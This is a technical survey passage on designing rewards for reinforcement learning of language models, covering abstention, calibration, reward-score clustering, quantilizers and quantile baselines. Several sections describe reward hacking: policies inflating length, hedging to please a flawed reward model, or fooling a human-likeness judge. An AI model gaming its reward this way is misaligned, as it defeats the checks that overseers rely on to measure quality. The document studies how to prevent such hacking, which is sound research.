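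A designer can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead of punishing errors. If the reward for abstaining is a, answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds (a + c)/(1 + c). This threshold depends only on where the reward for abstaining lies between the other two, so rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers have the same threshold as 1, 0 and −1. After GRPO normalises the rewards, the two schemes also give the same advantages.

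### A third level for abstention

*TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO to train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On four benchmarks of factual questions, it reports 28.9 percent fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning and a 21.1 percent improvement in truthfulness, a score that penalizes wrong answers.

The effect of adding a third reward level for abstention depends on how well the policy does on the question. Suppose four of eight responses are right, two abstain and two are wrong. Under pass/fail rewards, the abstentions and the wrong answers all get an advantage of −1. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the abstentions get −0.30 and the wrong answers −1.51, so the update still discourages abstention, but less than it discourages errors. If one response is right, two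 abstain and five are wrong, the abstentions get a positive advantage of 0.71. The three-level reward reinforces abstention exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which matches the 50 percent confidence threshold for answering when the penalty for an error is 1.

The third level has an effect only if the policy sometimes abstains. If all eight responses to a question are wrong, they receive the same reward under three levels, just as they do under two. If the policy abstains once and answers wrongly seven times, the rewards differ, and the update strongly reinforces the abstention.

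Abstention can also become a trap, like the copied programs. If a model solves a mathematics problem 10 percent of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, attempting the problem earns −0.8 on average, while abstaining earns 0. A policy that learns to abstain stops producing the rare correct solutions it could learn from. This matters more for skills that training is supposed to build than for obscure facts, which a model can't work out by practising. So a penalty for wrong answers is probably safer once the policy has learned most of what it can from pass/fail rewards.

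### Rewarding accurate confidence

A fixed penalty builds one level of caution into the policy, but a doctor and a quiz player need different levels. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead ask the model to state its confidence q with each answer. Their method, RLCR, gives the reward

R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward works out to 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model does best by stating its true confidence, and it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because p² grows with p.

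The pass/fail term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the highest possible score by giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 under pass/fail training to 0.03, with little change in accuracy. Users of such a model can set the required confidence after training, using the formula c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty they assign to an error.

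A separate value network can learn the same probabilities from pass/fail rewards. In *Knowing When to Ask*, such a network predicts from the question how likely the model is to end up with a right answer, and training minimises the squared difference between that prediction and the reward of 0 or 1. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up with a right answer on 12 percent of questions with predictions below 0.1 and 92 percent of those with predictions above 0.9.

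Instead of guessing, that model can search for the answer. No reward penalised searching, but on questions it could answer from memory, the model searched 53 percent less often than the strongest comparison model. The value network needed careful preparation on a mix of questions the model could and could not answer by itself. Without this phase, the network's predictions differed from the actual success rate by an average of 0.238 instead of 0.043, and accuracy on HotpotQA was about 9 points lower.

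## Rounding the scores of a learned reward model

A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality, so two equally good responses can get different scores. The model learns from human preferences, which partly reflect length, tone and personal taste. If it consistently gives longer answers higher scores, averaging over many samples won't remove the error, and the policy can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while actual quality stays the same or falls.

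Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested whether rounding the scores prevents this. One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scores the answer Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won a title. Jack Sock, who didn't, gets −18.8.

Equally good responses in a GRPO group should get the same score, but a reward model almost always scores them differently, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies the difference. Razin and colleagues found that policies learn faster when rewards vary more, but Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variation helps only if it comes from responses of different quality.

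### Discriminative ability and specificity

Let u(a) be the true quality of response a, r(a) its score, and ε a tolerance below which a difference in score doesn't count. Viswanathan and colleagues define two measures:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

Discriminative ability is how often a reward model gives a better response a clearly higher score, and specificity is how often it gives equally good responses about the same score. A reward model with low specificity is oversensitive. Standard benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, because they assume that one response to each prompt is better than the others.

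A reward model can rank perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality takes whole-number values and the score is

r = s × u + d + η,

where s is the gap in score between neighbouring quality classes, d is a constant and η is the error. If the error is always smaller than s/2 in either direction, it can never reverse the order of a better and a worse response. Two equally good responses still almost never get identical scores, so with zero tolerance the specificity is 0.

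A tolerance only partly solves the problem. If errors are spread evenly over the allowed range and the tolerance ε is expressed as a fraction of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). A tolerance of 0.5 gives 87.5 and 75 percent, respectively. Their average is highest at a tolerance of two thirds, where it reaches 83.3 percent.

If true quality is binary, a threshold midway between the average scores of good and bad responses brings both measures to 100 percent. But if the threshold is a tenth of s too high, 10 percent of good responses fall below it. Discriminative ability then drops to 90 percent, and 18 percent of pairs of good responses get different labels.

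When the errors are normally distributed, no threshold is perfect. Suppose the gap s is twice the standard deviation of the errors. With zero tolerance, raw scores rank 92 percent of good–bad pairs correctly and reverse 8 percent. A midway threshold ranks 71 percent correctly, ties 27 percent and reverses 2.5 percent, while specificity rises from 0 to 73 percent. Most of the loss in discriminative ability therefore comes from ties, which slow learning but don't push the policy in the wrong direction.

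Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midway threshold raises the average of the two measures at every noise level and for every tolerance smaller than s. The average weights the two equally, but a policy that seldom produces a good response may need discriminative ability more.

These results don't contradict Cohen's argument that measurement error is no reason to split a score, because Cohen assumed that quality varies smoothly. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality falls into separate classes, on the grounds that people can perceive only limited differences between responses. Their assumption seems reasonable for factual questions, but less so for essays.

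### Grouping scores that may be equivalent

In practice, nobody knows where the classes lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each prompt. They score each response four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2 percent of the network's units, and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. For responses with scores rᵢ and rⱼ and standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, the probability that the true scores lie within Δ of each other is

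Φ((Δ − D)/σ) − Φ((−Δ − D)/σ),

where D = rᵢ − rⱼ, σ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ², and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The algorithm, called reward clustering, merges responses into groups, starting with the most similar. Every pair in a group must have a probability above a limit p*, so responses with distant scores can't end up in the same group through a chain of small gaps. The algorithm then assigns the groups whole-number rewards in order of average score. The number of levels varies between prompts, and if all the responses are similar enough, they all get the same reward.

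For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8 after trying settings on 13 handwritten prompts. If each score in the Wimbledon example has a standard deviation of 2, two responses can share a level when their scores are less than about 7.6 apart. The table shows the result for seven of the responses.

| Answer | Won a title in 2019 | Raw score | Level after clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
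| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 2 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 2 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 1 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 1 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 1 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 1 |

Clustering removes the differences among the top three, and Sock no longer ranks above Farah. But clustering can't correct the reward model's large error about the two champions in men's doubles, who now share a level with the wrong answers.

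Scoring each response 3, 4, 8 or 12 times made almost no difference to the results. Since three samples give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, the fixed distance Δ probably accounts for most of the effect. Dropout also can't reveal an error that the network makes consistently, because every repeated score would contain it.

### Tests on prompts with several right answers

RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, includes a set of prompts, each with one or more right answers and at least three wrong ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all right answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They set the tolerance to 10 percent of the spread of scores, which suited the raw scores best in most cases. Each cell in the table gives discriminative ability first and specificity second, in percent.

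| Reward model | Raw scores | Median split | Clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

The median split does badly because it labels half the responses positive no matter how many are right. If two of eight answers are right and the reward model ranks them first, the split also labels two wrong answers positive. Only 67 percent of right–wrong pairs then get different labels, which is close to the figures in the table. If all eight answers are equally good, the split still gives different labels to 57 percent of pairs.

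Clustering raises the average of the two measures for all four reward models. Averaging the four dropout scores doesn't, so the benefit comes from the grouping.

There are two reasons for caution. RewardBench 2's accuracy measure requires every right answer to score above every wrong one, and clustering lowered this accuracy from 99.0 to 74.5 percent for Skywork V1 and from 83.3 to 35.3 percent for GRM. The paper also reports Skywork V1's specificity at the default setting as 43.6 percent when comparing different numbers of dropout samples, but as 52.5 percent elsewhere. The lower figure would be hardly better than the specificity of the raw scores.

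### Training on clustered rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues next built reward models with a known flaw. They trained each model on pairs of responses. In most pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10 or 20 percent, the two were equally correct, but the preferred one used more hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The reward models therefore rewarded both correctness and hedging.

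Policies trained on the raw scores first became more correct, then got worse as training continued, and the decline was severe when 20 percent of pairs favored hedging. One policy answered a riddle with "casino" early in training, but later added "possibly" to almost every phrase. With clustered rewards, the policy hedged less and gave the same sensible answer at steps 64 and 112. Clipping the most extreme scores, rather than clustering, worked well when 10 percent of pairs favored hedging but failed badly at 20 percent.

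For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO with the four public reward models and two strengths of KL penalty. They tested it on instruction following, school mathematics and the harder MATH problems, which gave 24 comparisons, each between three runs with clustering and three without. Clustering improved performance in 10 comparisons and made it significantly worse in none. The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent, with the standard deviation across runs. Before training, the model scored 47.2.

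| Reward model | KL penalty β | Raw scores | Clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
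| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

On MATH, clustering helped most in the three cases where training on raw scores had lowered accuracy below its starting value of 47.2, one with GRM and two with ArmoRM. In each case, clustering made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. So on this benchmark, clustering mainly protected the policy from poor reward models.

The finding of "none significantly worse" also depends on a weak test. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent. The drop wasn't significant because one of the three clustered runs collapsed, which made the standard deviation very large. The policy in that run answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred with raw scores.

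These experiments all used the same base model and learning algorithm. Clustering added about 15 percent to training time, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that it could slow learning enough to lower the best performance a model reaches.

### Delayed reward hacking in Echo-N1

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared continuous and pass/fail rewards while training a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot. One of their reward models, WorldPM, picked the preferred response in 98 percent of test pairs. When they trained a policy on WorldPM's scores, the policy's responses soon grew to the maximum length. The preferred responses in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, and the reward model had learned to overvalue length.

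Two changes delayed the hacking. The first replaced the free-standing score with the probability that a response is better than a fixed reference answer, and the hacking began after about 4,000 samples instead of about 3,000. The second rounded that probability to a yes or no, which delayed the hacking further.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that discrete rewards are harder to exploit and closer to how people compare answers. A simpler explanation is that a pass/fail reward stops rising once a response beats the reference, while a continuous reward keeps rising as the response gets longer. They compared training curves for one reward model, so it is hard to say how large or reliable the delay is.

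### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

Quantilization, a theoretical proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. If the base distribution is human behaviour, for example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top 10 percent of what a human might do.

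If γ(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer chooses a with probability of at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

We can bound the harm without knowing what it is. If human actions cause an average of 0.01 units of unmeasured harm, the top 10 percent cause at most 0.1 units on average, and the top 1 percent at most 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples with only one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the highest score might find the rotten one.

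Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher proxy reward. In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from the action whose probability has grown the most, so the guarantee holds only if no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. To maximize proxy reward within that limit, a policy raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. According to a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers*, this theorem is more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which the KL penalty already covers.

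A pass/fail reward with a KL penalty gives a similar guarantee. If a fraction p of the reference policy's responses pass, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each passing response by less than 1/p. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses exploits a flaw in the reward model, and the others all score about the same. With raw scores and β = 1, the exploit makes up 13 percent of the optimal policy's responses if it scores 5 points higher than the others, and 96 percent if it scores 10 points higher. If the scores are rounded to pass/fail and half of the reference policy's responses pass, the exploit makes up less than 0.2 percent, however high its raw score.

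A strict threshold weakens the protection against exploits, because if only one response in 1,000 passes, every passing response might be an exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With a suitable threshold, if at most 0.1 percent of states have a false reward, the agent loses at most about 6 percent of the maximum reward on average. This guarantee requires many more states to pass the threshold than have false rewards.

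Repetition weakens the protection too. If each round of training samples from the latest policy and keeps the top half of the responses, an exploit can become twice as likely each round, or up to 1,024 times as likely after ten rounds. Similarly, if an agent quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 1/8, a harmful combination can become 64 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

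Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also fails if the proxy reward can miss benefits as well as harms. Large harms and equally large benefits then cancel out in the base distribution's average, but the top fraction may contain the harms without the benefits. If there is no limit on the size of either, only imitating the whole base distribution has a guarantee.

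Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy reward measured how far it leaned. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the reinforcement learners on true reward in all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitation of all the demonstrations on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two.

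### Errors that cross the threshold

Rounding removes the incentive to exploit errors that leave a response at the same level, but not errors that move it to a higher one. A comment under *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. With a single pass mark, good teachers can pass without teaching to the test, but weak teachers still have an incentive to do it. A policy is in the same position as the weak teachers on prompts where its honest answers fail and an exploit passes.

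Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with another pass/fail reward, which gave 1 if a judge model classified a reply as sounding human. The policy's reward kept rising while its replies became stranger. General-purpose language models were poor judges. Three leading ones were right on 42 to 51 percent of ordinary test cases, and on 12.5 to 32.3 percent of a set built from replies that a judge had wrongly passed during training.

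A specially trained judge that was given only the reply was much more accurate, at about 91 percent on both sets. Training on its outputs still produced natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation, an error the judge couldn't detect without the earlier messages. A version that was also given those messages scored only 31.3 percent on the difficult set but led to better-balanced replies, so the missing context mattered more than test accuracy or the number of levels.

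Even rounding the true reward can create opportunities for hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that a proxy that ignores small differences between roughly equivalent outcomes is usually hackable. For instance, a pass mark can favor a safe action over a gamble with a higher average reward, as in the earlier example of actions A and B. Rounding avoids this problem if the responses in each level are equally good, as Viswanathan and colleagues assume.

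A finer reward can be harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge of empathy to choose between two replies and explain its choice. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the reward soon stopped rising and accuracy on new cases then fell, because the judge had learned to rely on superficial style. Multiplying this pass/fail reward by a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning reduced the reward for correct verdicts with poor reasoning and left the reward for wrong verdicts at zero. With this change, accuracy kept rising throughout training.

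## Absolute standards and relative cut-offs

The meaning of a positive label depends on where the threshold comes from. The label can mean that a response is good by a fixed standard, good compared with everything in a dataset, or merely better than the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. The table lists five sources for the threshold.

| Source of the threshold | What a positive label means | When the threshold moves |
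| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed standard, such as "all tests pass" | The response is good enough | Never |
| The whole dataset | The response is among the best stored, perhaps because its prompt is easy | When someone recomputes it on new data |
| The samples from one task | The response is good for this kind of task | When someone recomputes it on new data |
| The group of responses to one prompt | The response beats the policy's other current attempts | With every new group |
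| The expected value of one situation | The response did better than the policy usually does from there | When the value function is retrained |

Amin and colleagues compare each robot action with the value expected in its situation, then apply a separate threshold for each task to the difference.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose a policy answers an easy prompt and a hard prompt four times each. The table shows four ways to label the eight answers. The median reward is 0.67 for the whole dataset, 0.93 for the easy prompt and 0.125 for the hard one. A perfect value function would predict each prompt's average reward, which is 0.89 for the easy prompt and 0.23 for the hard one.

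| Prompt | Score | Fixed standard of 0.8 | Dataset median | Prompt's own median | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.72 | − | + | − | − |
| Easy | 0.92 | + | + | − | + |
| Easy | 0.94 | + | + | + | + |
| Easy | 0.98 | + | + | + | + |
| Hard | 0.05 | − | − | − | − |
| Hard | 0.10 | − | − | − | − |
| Hard | 0.15 | − | − | + | − |
| Hard | 0.62 | − | − | + | + |

A cut-off at the dataset median gives every answer to the easy prompt a positive label and every answer to the hard prompt a negative one. The label therefore identifies only the prompt, which the policy already has as input. Training only on positive samples gives equal weight to the answers that scored 0.72 and 0.98, and leaves out the hard prompt.

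The problem is less extreme but still large when difficulty varies smoothly. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each prompt, and the prompts' averages are also normally distributed, with twice the standard deviation. A dataset-wide median split then keeps, on average, about 32 percent of the variance within a prompt, compared with 64 percent for a separate median split on each prompt. If only the top tenth counts as positive, the figures are 14 and 34 percent.

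Using the per-prompt median as the threshold keeps a prompt's difficulty from affecting the labels, but the labels also stop reflecting whether an answer is good enough. The median marks 0.15 as positive on the hard prompt and 0.92 as negative on the easy one. If all four answers to the hard prompt were worthless, two would still be labeled positive. A threshold at the expected value doesn't force half the labels to be positive, and on the hard prompt it marks only 0.62 as positive. But this threshold depends on an accurate prediction. A value function that predicted 0.7 for the hard prompt would label all four answers negative.

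The fixed standard has the clearest meaning, but it distinguishes between answers only while the policy's scores are near it. It currently gives no positives on the hard prompt, and it will give no negatives once every answer scores above 0.8. At both extremes, all the answers in most groups get the same reward.

### The ratchet

A threshold set relative to the policy's own responses rises as the policy improves. Suppose the policy samples many responses, keeps the better half, learns to reproduce exactly those in their original proportions, and repeats. After one round it produces the top half of the original distribution, after two the top quarter, and after n rounds the top 2⁻ⁿ. Keeping the top fraction q of a distribution gives a KL divergence of log(1/q) from it, so after n rounds the policy's divergence from the original is n log 2, which is 6.9 nats for ten rounds.

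Each round of keeping the top half of responses moves the policy another 0.69 nats from the original, but the gains shrink. If the original scores are normally distributed, the average rises by 0.80 standard deviations in the first round, 0.47 in the second and 0.38 in the third, and by about 3.4 over ten rounds. With a fixed standard that 10 percent of the original responses meet, the first round moves the policy 2.3 nats and raises the average by 1.75 standard deviations. Further rounds change nothing because every response now passes. The halving policy's average exceeds that level in the fourth round and keeps rising.

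Imitating the better of two samples has nearly the same effect as keeping the better half of the samples. If a response scores at most s with probability F(s), the better of two scores at most s with probability F(s)². A second round gives F(s)⁴, so n rounds amount to picking the best of 2ⁿ samples from the original policy.

Real training can turn out better or worse than this calculation suggests. A network can generalise and produce responses better than any it sampled at the start. A moving threshold is then useful because a fixed one would have stopped giving a signal. Lu and colleagues recompute their quantiles for this reason as their text model improves. But when the remaining responses are equally good and differ only in scorer error, each halving still uses up 0.69 nats and selects only for error.

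A KL penalty towards the original policy can stop the ratchet. Let the reward be 1 for responses above the current policy's median and 0 for the rest. The policy is at rest when the penalty balances this reward, which happens when its median lies at the top

1/(1 + e^(1/β))

of the original distribution. With β = 0.5, that is the top 12 percent, and with β = 0.2 it is the top 0.7 percent. Updating the reference policy after each round removes the brake.

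### The median as a baseline

GRPO uses a relative cut-off too, the group's mean, though it keeps the distances from it. Several methods subtract the group's median or another quantile instead. With pass/fail rewards this changes which responses the policy learns from. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive the result for the κ-quantile, where κ = 0.5 is the median. When all rewards are 0 or 1, so is their quantile:

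baseline = 0 if p ≤ 1 − κ, and 1 if p > 1 − κ,

where p is the share of the group that passes. On a hard prompt the baseline is 0, so passes have an advantage of 1 and failures 0. On an easy prompt it is 1, so passes have an advantage of 0 and failures −1. The policy learns only from successes on hard prompts and only from failures on easy ones.

This discards less than it seems to. Averaged over all of a policy's responses, the direction that makes the sampled response more likely is zero, because raising some probabilities must lower others. If g₊ is the average direction of the passes and g₋ that of the failures, then

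p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋ = 0.

Pushing up the passes therefore has the same average effect as pushing down the failures, and in a large group either one alone gives the full gradient of the pass rate, p. The baseline mainly affects noise. If passes and failures move the policy about equally strongly, the mean squared size of an update is proportional to p with a baseline of 0, to 1 − p with a baseline of 1, and to p(1 − p) with the mean reward as the baseline. At a pass rate of 10 percent, using the median instead of the mean makes the mean squared update only slightly larger (0.10 against 0.09), but at 50 percent it makes it twice as large.

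The choice also affects how varied the policy's outputs remain, measured by the entropy of its token probabilities. Decugis and colleagues found that entropy collapses when successes get more total weight and rises when failures do. They trace this to Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step. Each update has only a tiny side effect on tokens the policy did not sample. These effects cancel when positive and negative advantages sum to zero. Otherwise, Adam enlarges the remainder, and all the rare tokens move up or down together. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned only from successes, whatever the difficulty, solved 29.4 percent on the first attempt, while one that used the mean as baseline solved 37.4 percent.

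Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, use the switch between the two cases to control entropy. They noticed that responses with negative advantages drove a surge in entropy early in DAPO training, after which accuracy levelled off. With κ = 0.4, failures get a nonzero advantage only when more than 60 percent of the group passes. If two of eight responses pass, each pass gets an advantage of 2.31 after division by the standard deviation and the failures get zero, whereas GRPO would give each pass 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven pass, the one failure gets −3.02 and the passes get zero. About 80 percent of responses had zero advantage during training.

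Replacing the mean with this quantile raised the single-attempt score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 39.7 to 48.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, but only from 32.7 to 34.9 percent on the 2025 AIME. Across four training recipes and three competitions, single-attempt accuracy rose in 10 of 12 comparisons and fell slightly in two. Wu and colleagues recommend κ = 0.4 when entropy is high and 0.6 when it is low. An experiment that removed each half of the rule in turn supports this. Ignoring failures on hard prompts gave nearly all the benefit when the training recipe allowed large upward updates, while ignoring successes on easy prompts mattered more when the recipe limited those updates.

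### Small groups and flipped signs

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) uses the median for another reason. In a group of two or four responses, one unusually high reward can raise the mean above the reward of a decent response and make that response's advantage negative. To test how much this matters, Kim randomly reversed the signs of some advantages in ordinary GRPO with eight responses, and found that reversing 5 percent of them lowered accuracy by about 4 percent. MC-GRPO samples one extra response, subtracts the median reward, and leaves the median response out of the update.

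The table shows the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, in percent. The middle column shows a control that also samples one extra response but keeps the mean and drops the response with the smallest advantage.

| Responses used per prompt | Mean | Mean, one extra sample | Median, one extra sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

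The extra sample alone doesn't explain the gain, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the first median run drew three responses or four. Gains at two responses ranged from 1.4 to 4.6 points across five combinations of model and dataset.

However, sign flips can't be the full explanation. If rewards are pass/fail, the mean always lies between 0 and 1, so a pass never gets a negative advantage and a failure never gets a positive one. A flip needs at least three reward levels. Kim's reward for GSM8K has three: 2 for an exact match, 1.5 for the right number in another format, and 0 for a wrong answer.

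Kim also replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the rewards from their median. In an odd-sized pass/fail group, more than half the rewards equal the median, so this deviation is always zero. The size of the advantage then depends on the small constant that prevents division by zero. Part of the effect may therefore come from a change in step size, as in other comparisons of normalisation.

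### Rewards as percentiles of the reference policy

A relative threshold needn't move. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), replace each reward by its percentile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

R(y) = share of reference responses that score no higher than y.

In the example above, the third-best answer to each prompt gets 0.5 and the best gets 1, whether the raw score was 0.62 or 0.98. Like a per-prompt median, this removes the effect of prompt difficulty from the reward, but it keeps more levels than the median does. The scale stays fixed because the reference policy does.

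The main benefit is mathematical. With raw rewards, the normalising number Z in the formula for the optimal policy is usually impossible to compute. Matrenok and colleagues estimate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses, because Z cancels. Percentiles of continuous scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so

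Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β (exp(1/β) − 1).

With Z known, training can use one response at a time, adjusting the policy by ordinary regression on stored data until β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) matches R(y) − β log Z.

The formula also limits how much more likely any response can become. The best response becomes exp(1/β)/Z times as likely, which is almost exactly 1/β when β is small. With β = 0.1, no response becomes much more than ten times as likely, however extreme its raw score. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth has nearly the same bound. The QRPO optimum changes the policy less, with an average percentile of 0.90 and a divergence of 1.3 nats, compared with 0.95 and 2.3 nats for the quantilizer. Matrenok and colleagues describe the QRPO optimum as roughly the best of 1/β + 1 samples, or 11 in this case.

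In practice, each percentile is estimated from between 1 and 20 reference responses, which makes the reward discrete again. With n reference responses, the estimate can take only n + 1 values, so a single reference response gives a pass/fail reward whose threshold is a randomly drawn response. A response at the 70th percentile passes with probability 0.7, so its average reward still equals its true percentile, as with random rounding. One reference response was enough for the best results on a dataset whose answers came from a stronger model and so mostly beat the reference anyway. When the training responses came from the reference policy, performance improved steadily with more reference responses.

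An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 50.6 percent of comparisons in AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after a correction for length. The three rival methods reached 46.3 to 49.2 percent. On programming problems, its solutions passed 32.7 percent of tests on average, compared with 30.2 percent after DPO and 20.9 percent before training. The comparison with DPO also includes the effect of turning test results into preference pairs, which don't record how much better one solution did than the other.

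*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same reward but counts a tie as half a win. A policy's average reward equals its win rate, the probability that one of its responses beats one from the reference policy. Maximising this reward under a KL penalty therefore gives the best trade-off between win rate and divergence.

How ties are counted matters little for continuous scores but a lot for pass/fail rewards. If the reference policy passes with probability p, the QRPO percentile, which counts ties in full, is 1 for a pass and 1 − p for a failure, a gap of only p. Counting ties as half gives 1 − p/2 and (1 − p)/2, a gap of 0.5 at every pass rate. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the optimal pass rate is 1.1 percent under the first rule and 60 percent under the second. A percentile reward that uses the first rule would therefore barely raise the pass rate on the hardest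 prompts.

### Equal-width and equal-frequency levels

With more than two levels, a designer can space the thresholds evenly along the score or set them so that each level holds an equal share of the samples. *PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in a system that rewrites prompts for image generators. The system grades each image from 1 to 10 on how well it matches the request, how attractive it is and how much people would like it.

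The first score is the share of yes/no questions about the image whose answers match the request. Tang and colleagues divide it into ten levels of equal width, so level 8 means a share of at least 70 but less than 80 percent. The top level starts at 90 percent, so an image with one mismatch in ten gets the same level as a perfect one. The other two scores come from learned models and have no natural unit, so their thresholds are deciles of the training set. An image at level 8 for attractiveness scores higher than about 70 percent of the training images. Once the training data is collected, these deciles stay fixed and act as an absolute standard.

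Tang and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of level, but normally distributed scores show the trade-off. Two random samples tie 10 percent of the time with deciles and 17 percent of the time with ten equal-width levels, whose thresholds are 0.6 standard deviations apart and centred on the mean. Deciles produce fewer ties because they put more thresholds where scores are dense, but a small error there more easily moves a sample to another level. If the standard deviation of the scorer's error is 0.05 times that of the scores, about 11 percent of samples change level with deciles and 7 percent with equal widths. Equal widths suit a score whose units mean something, as long as the samples don't bunch in one or two levels.

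Relative thresholds add another error because a group's median is only an estimate of the policy's true median for that prompt. Even with exact scores, splitting a group of four responses at its median gives an average of 19 percent of them a different label than the true median would. This falls to 14 percent for groups of eight and 10 percent for groups of 16. Most of the mislabeled responses are near the middle, where a wrong label does the least harm to average quality.

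### A rank that counts only above a floor

Since a fixed standard ignores differences among good responses and a group's rank ignores whether any are good, some methods combine the two. CoRPO, as Decugis and colleagues describe it, subtracts

max(r_min, group mean),

where r_min is the lowest acceptable reward. A response has a positive advantage only if it beats the group's average and also clears the floor. With a floor of 0.5, the hard prompt in the example has a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0.23, so only the answer at 0.62 is positive. The baseline for the easy prompt remains 0.89, and training continues to separate good answers from better ones. If every answer to the hard prompt scored below 0.5, all would be negative, whereas a median split would reinforce half of them.

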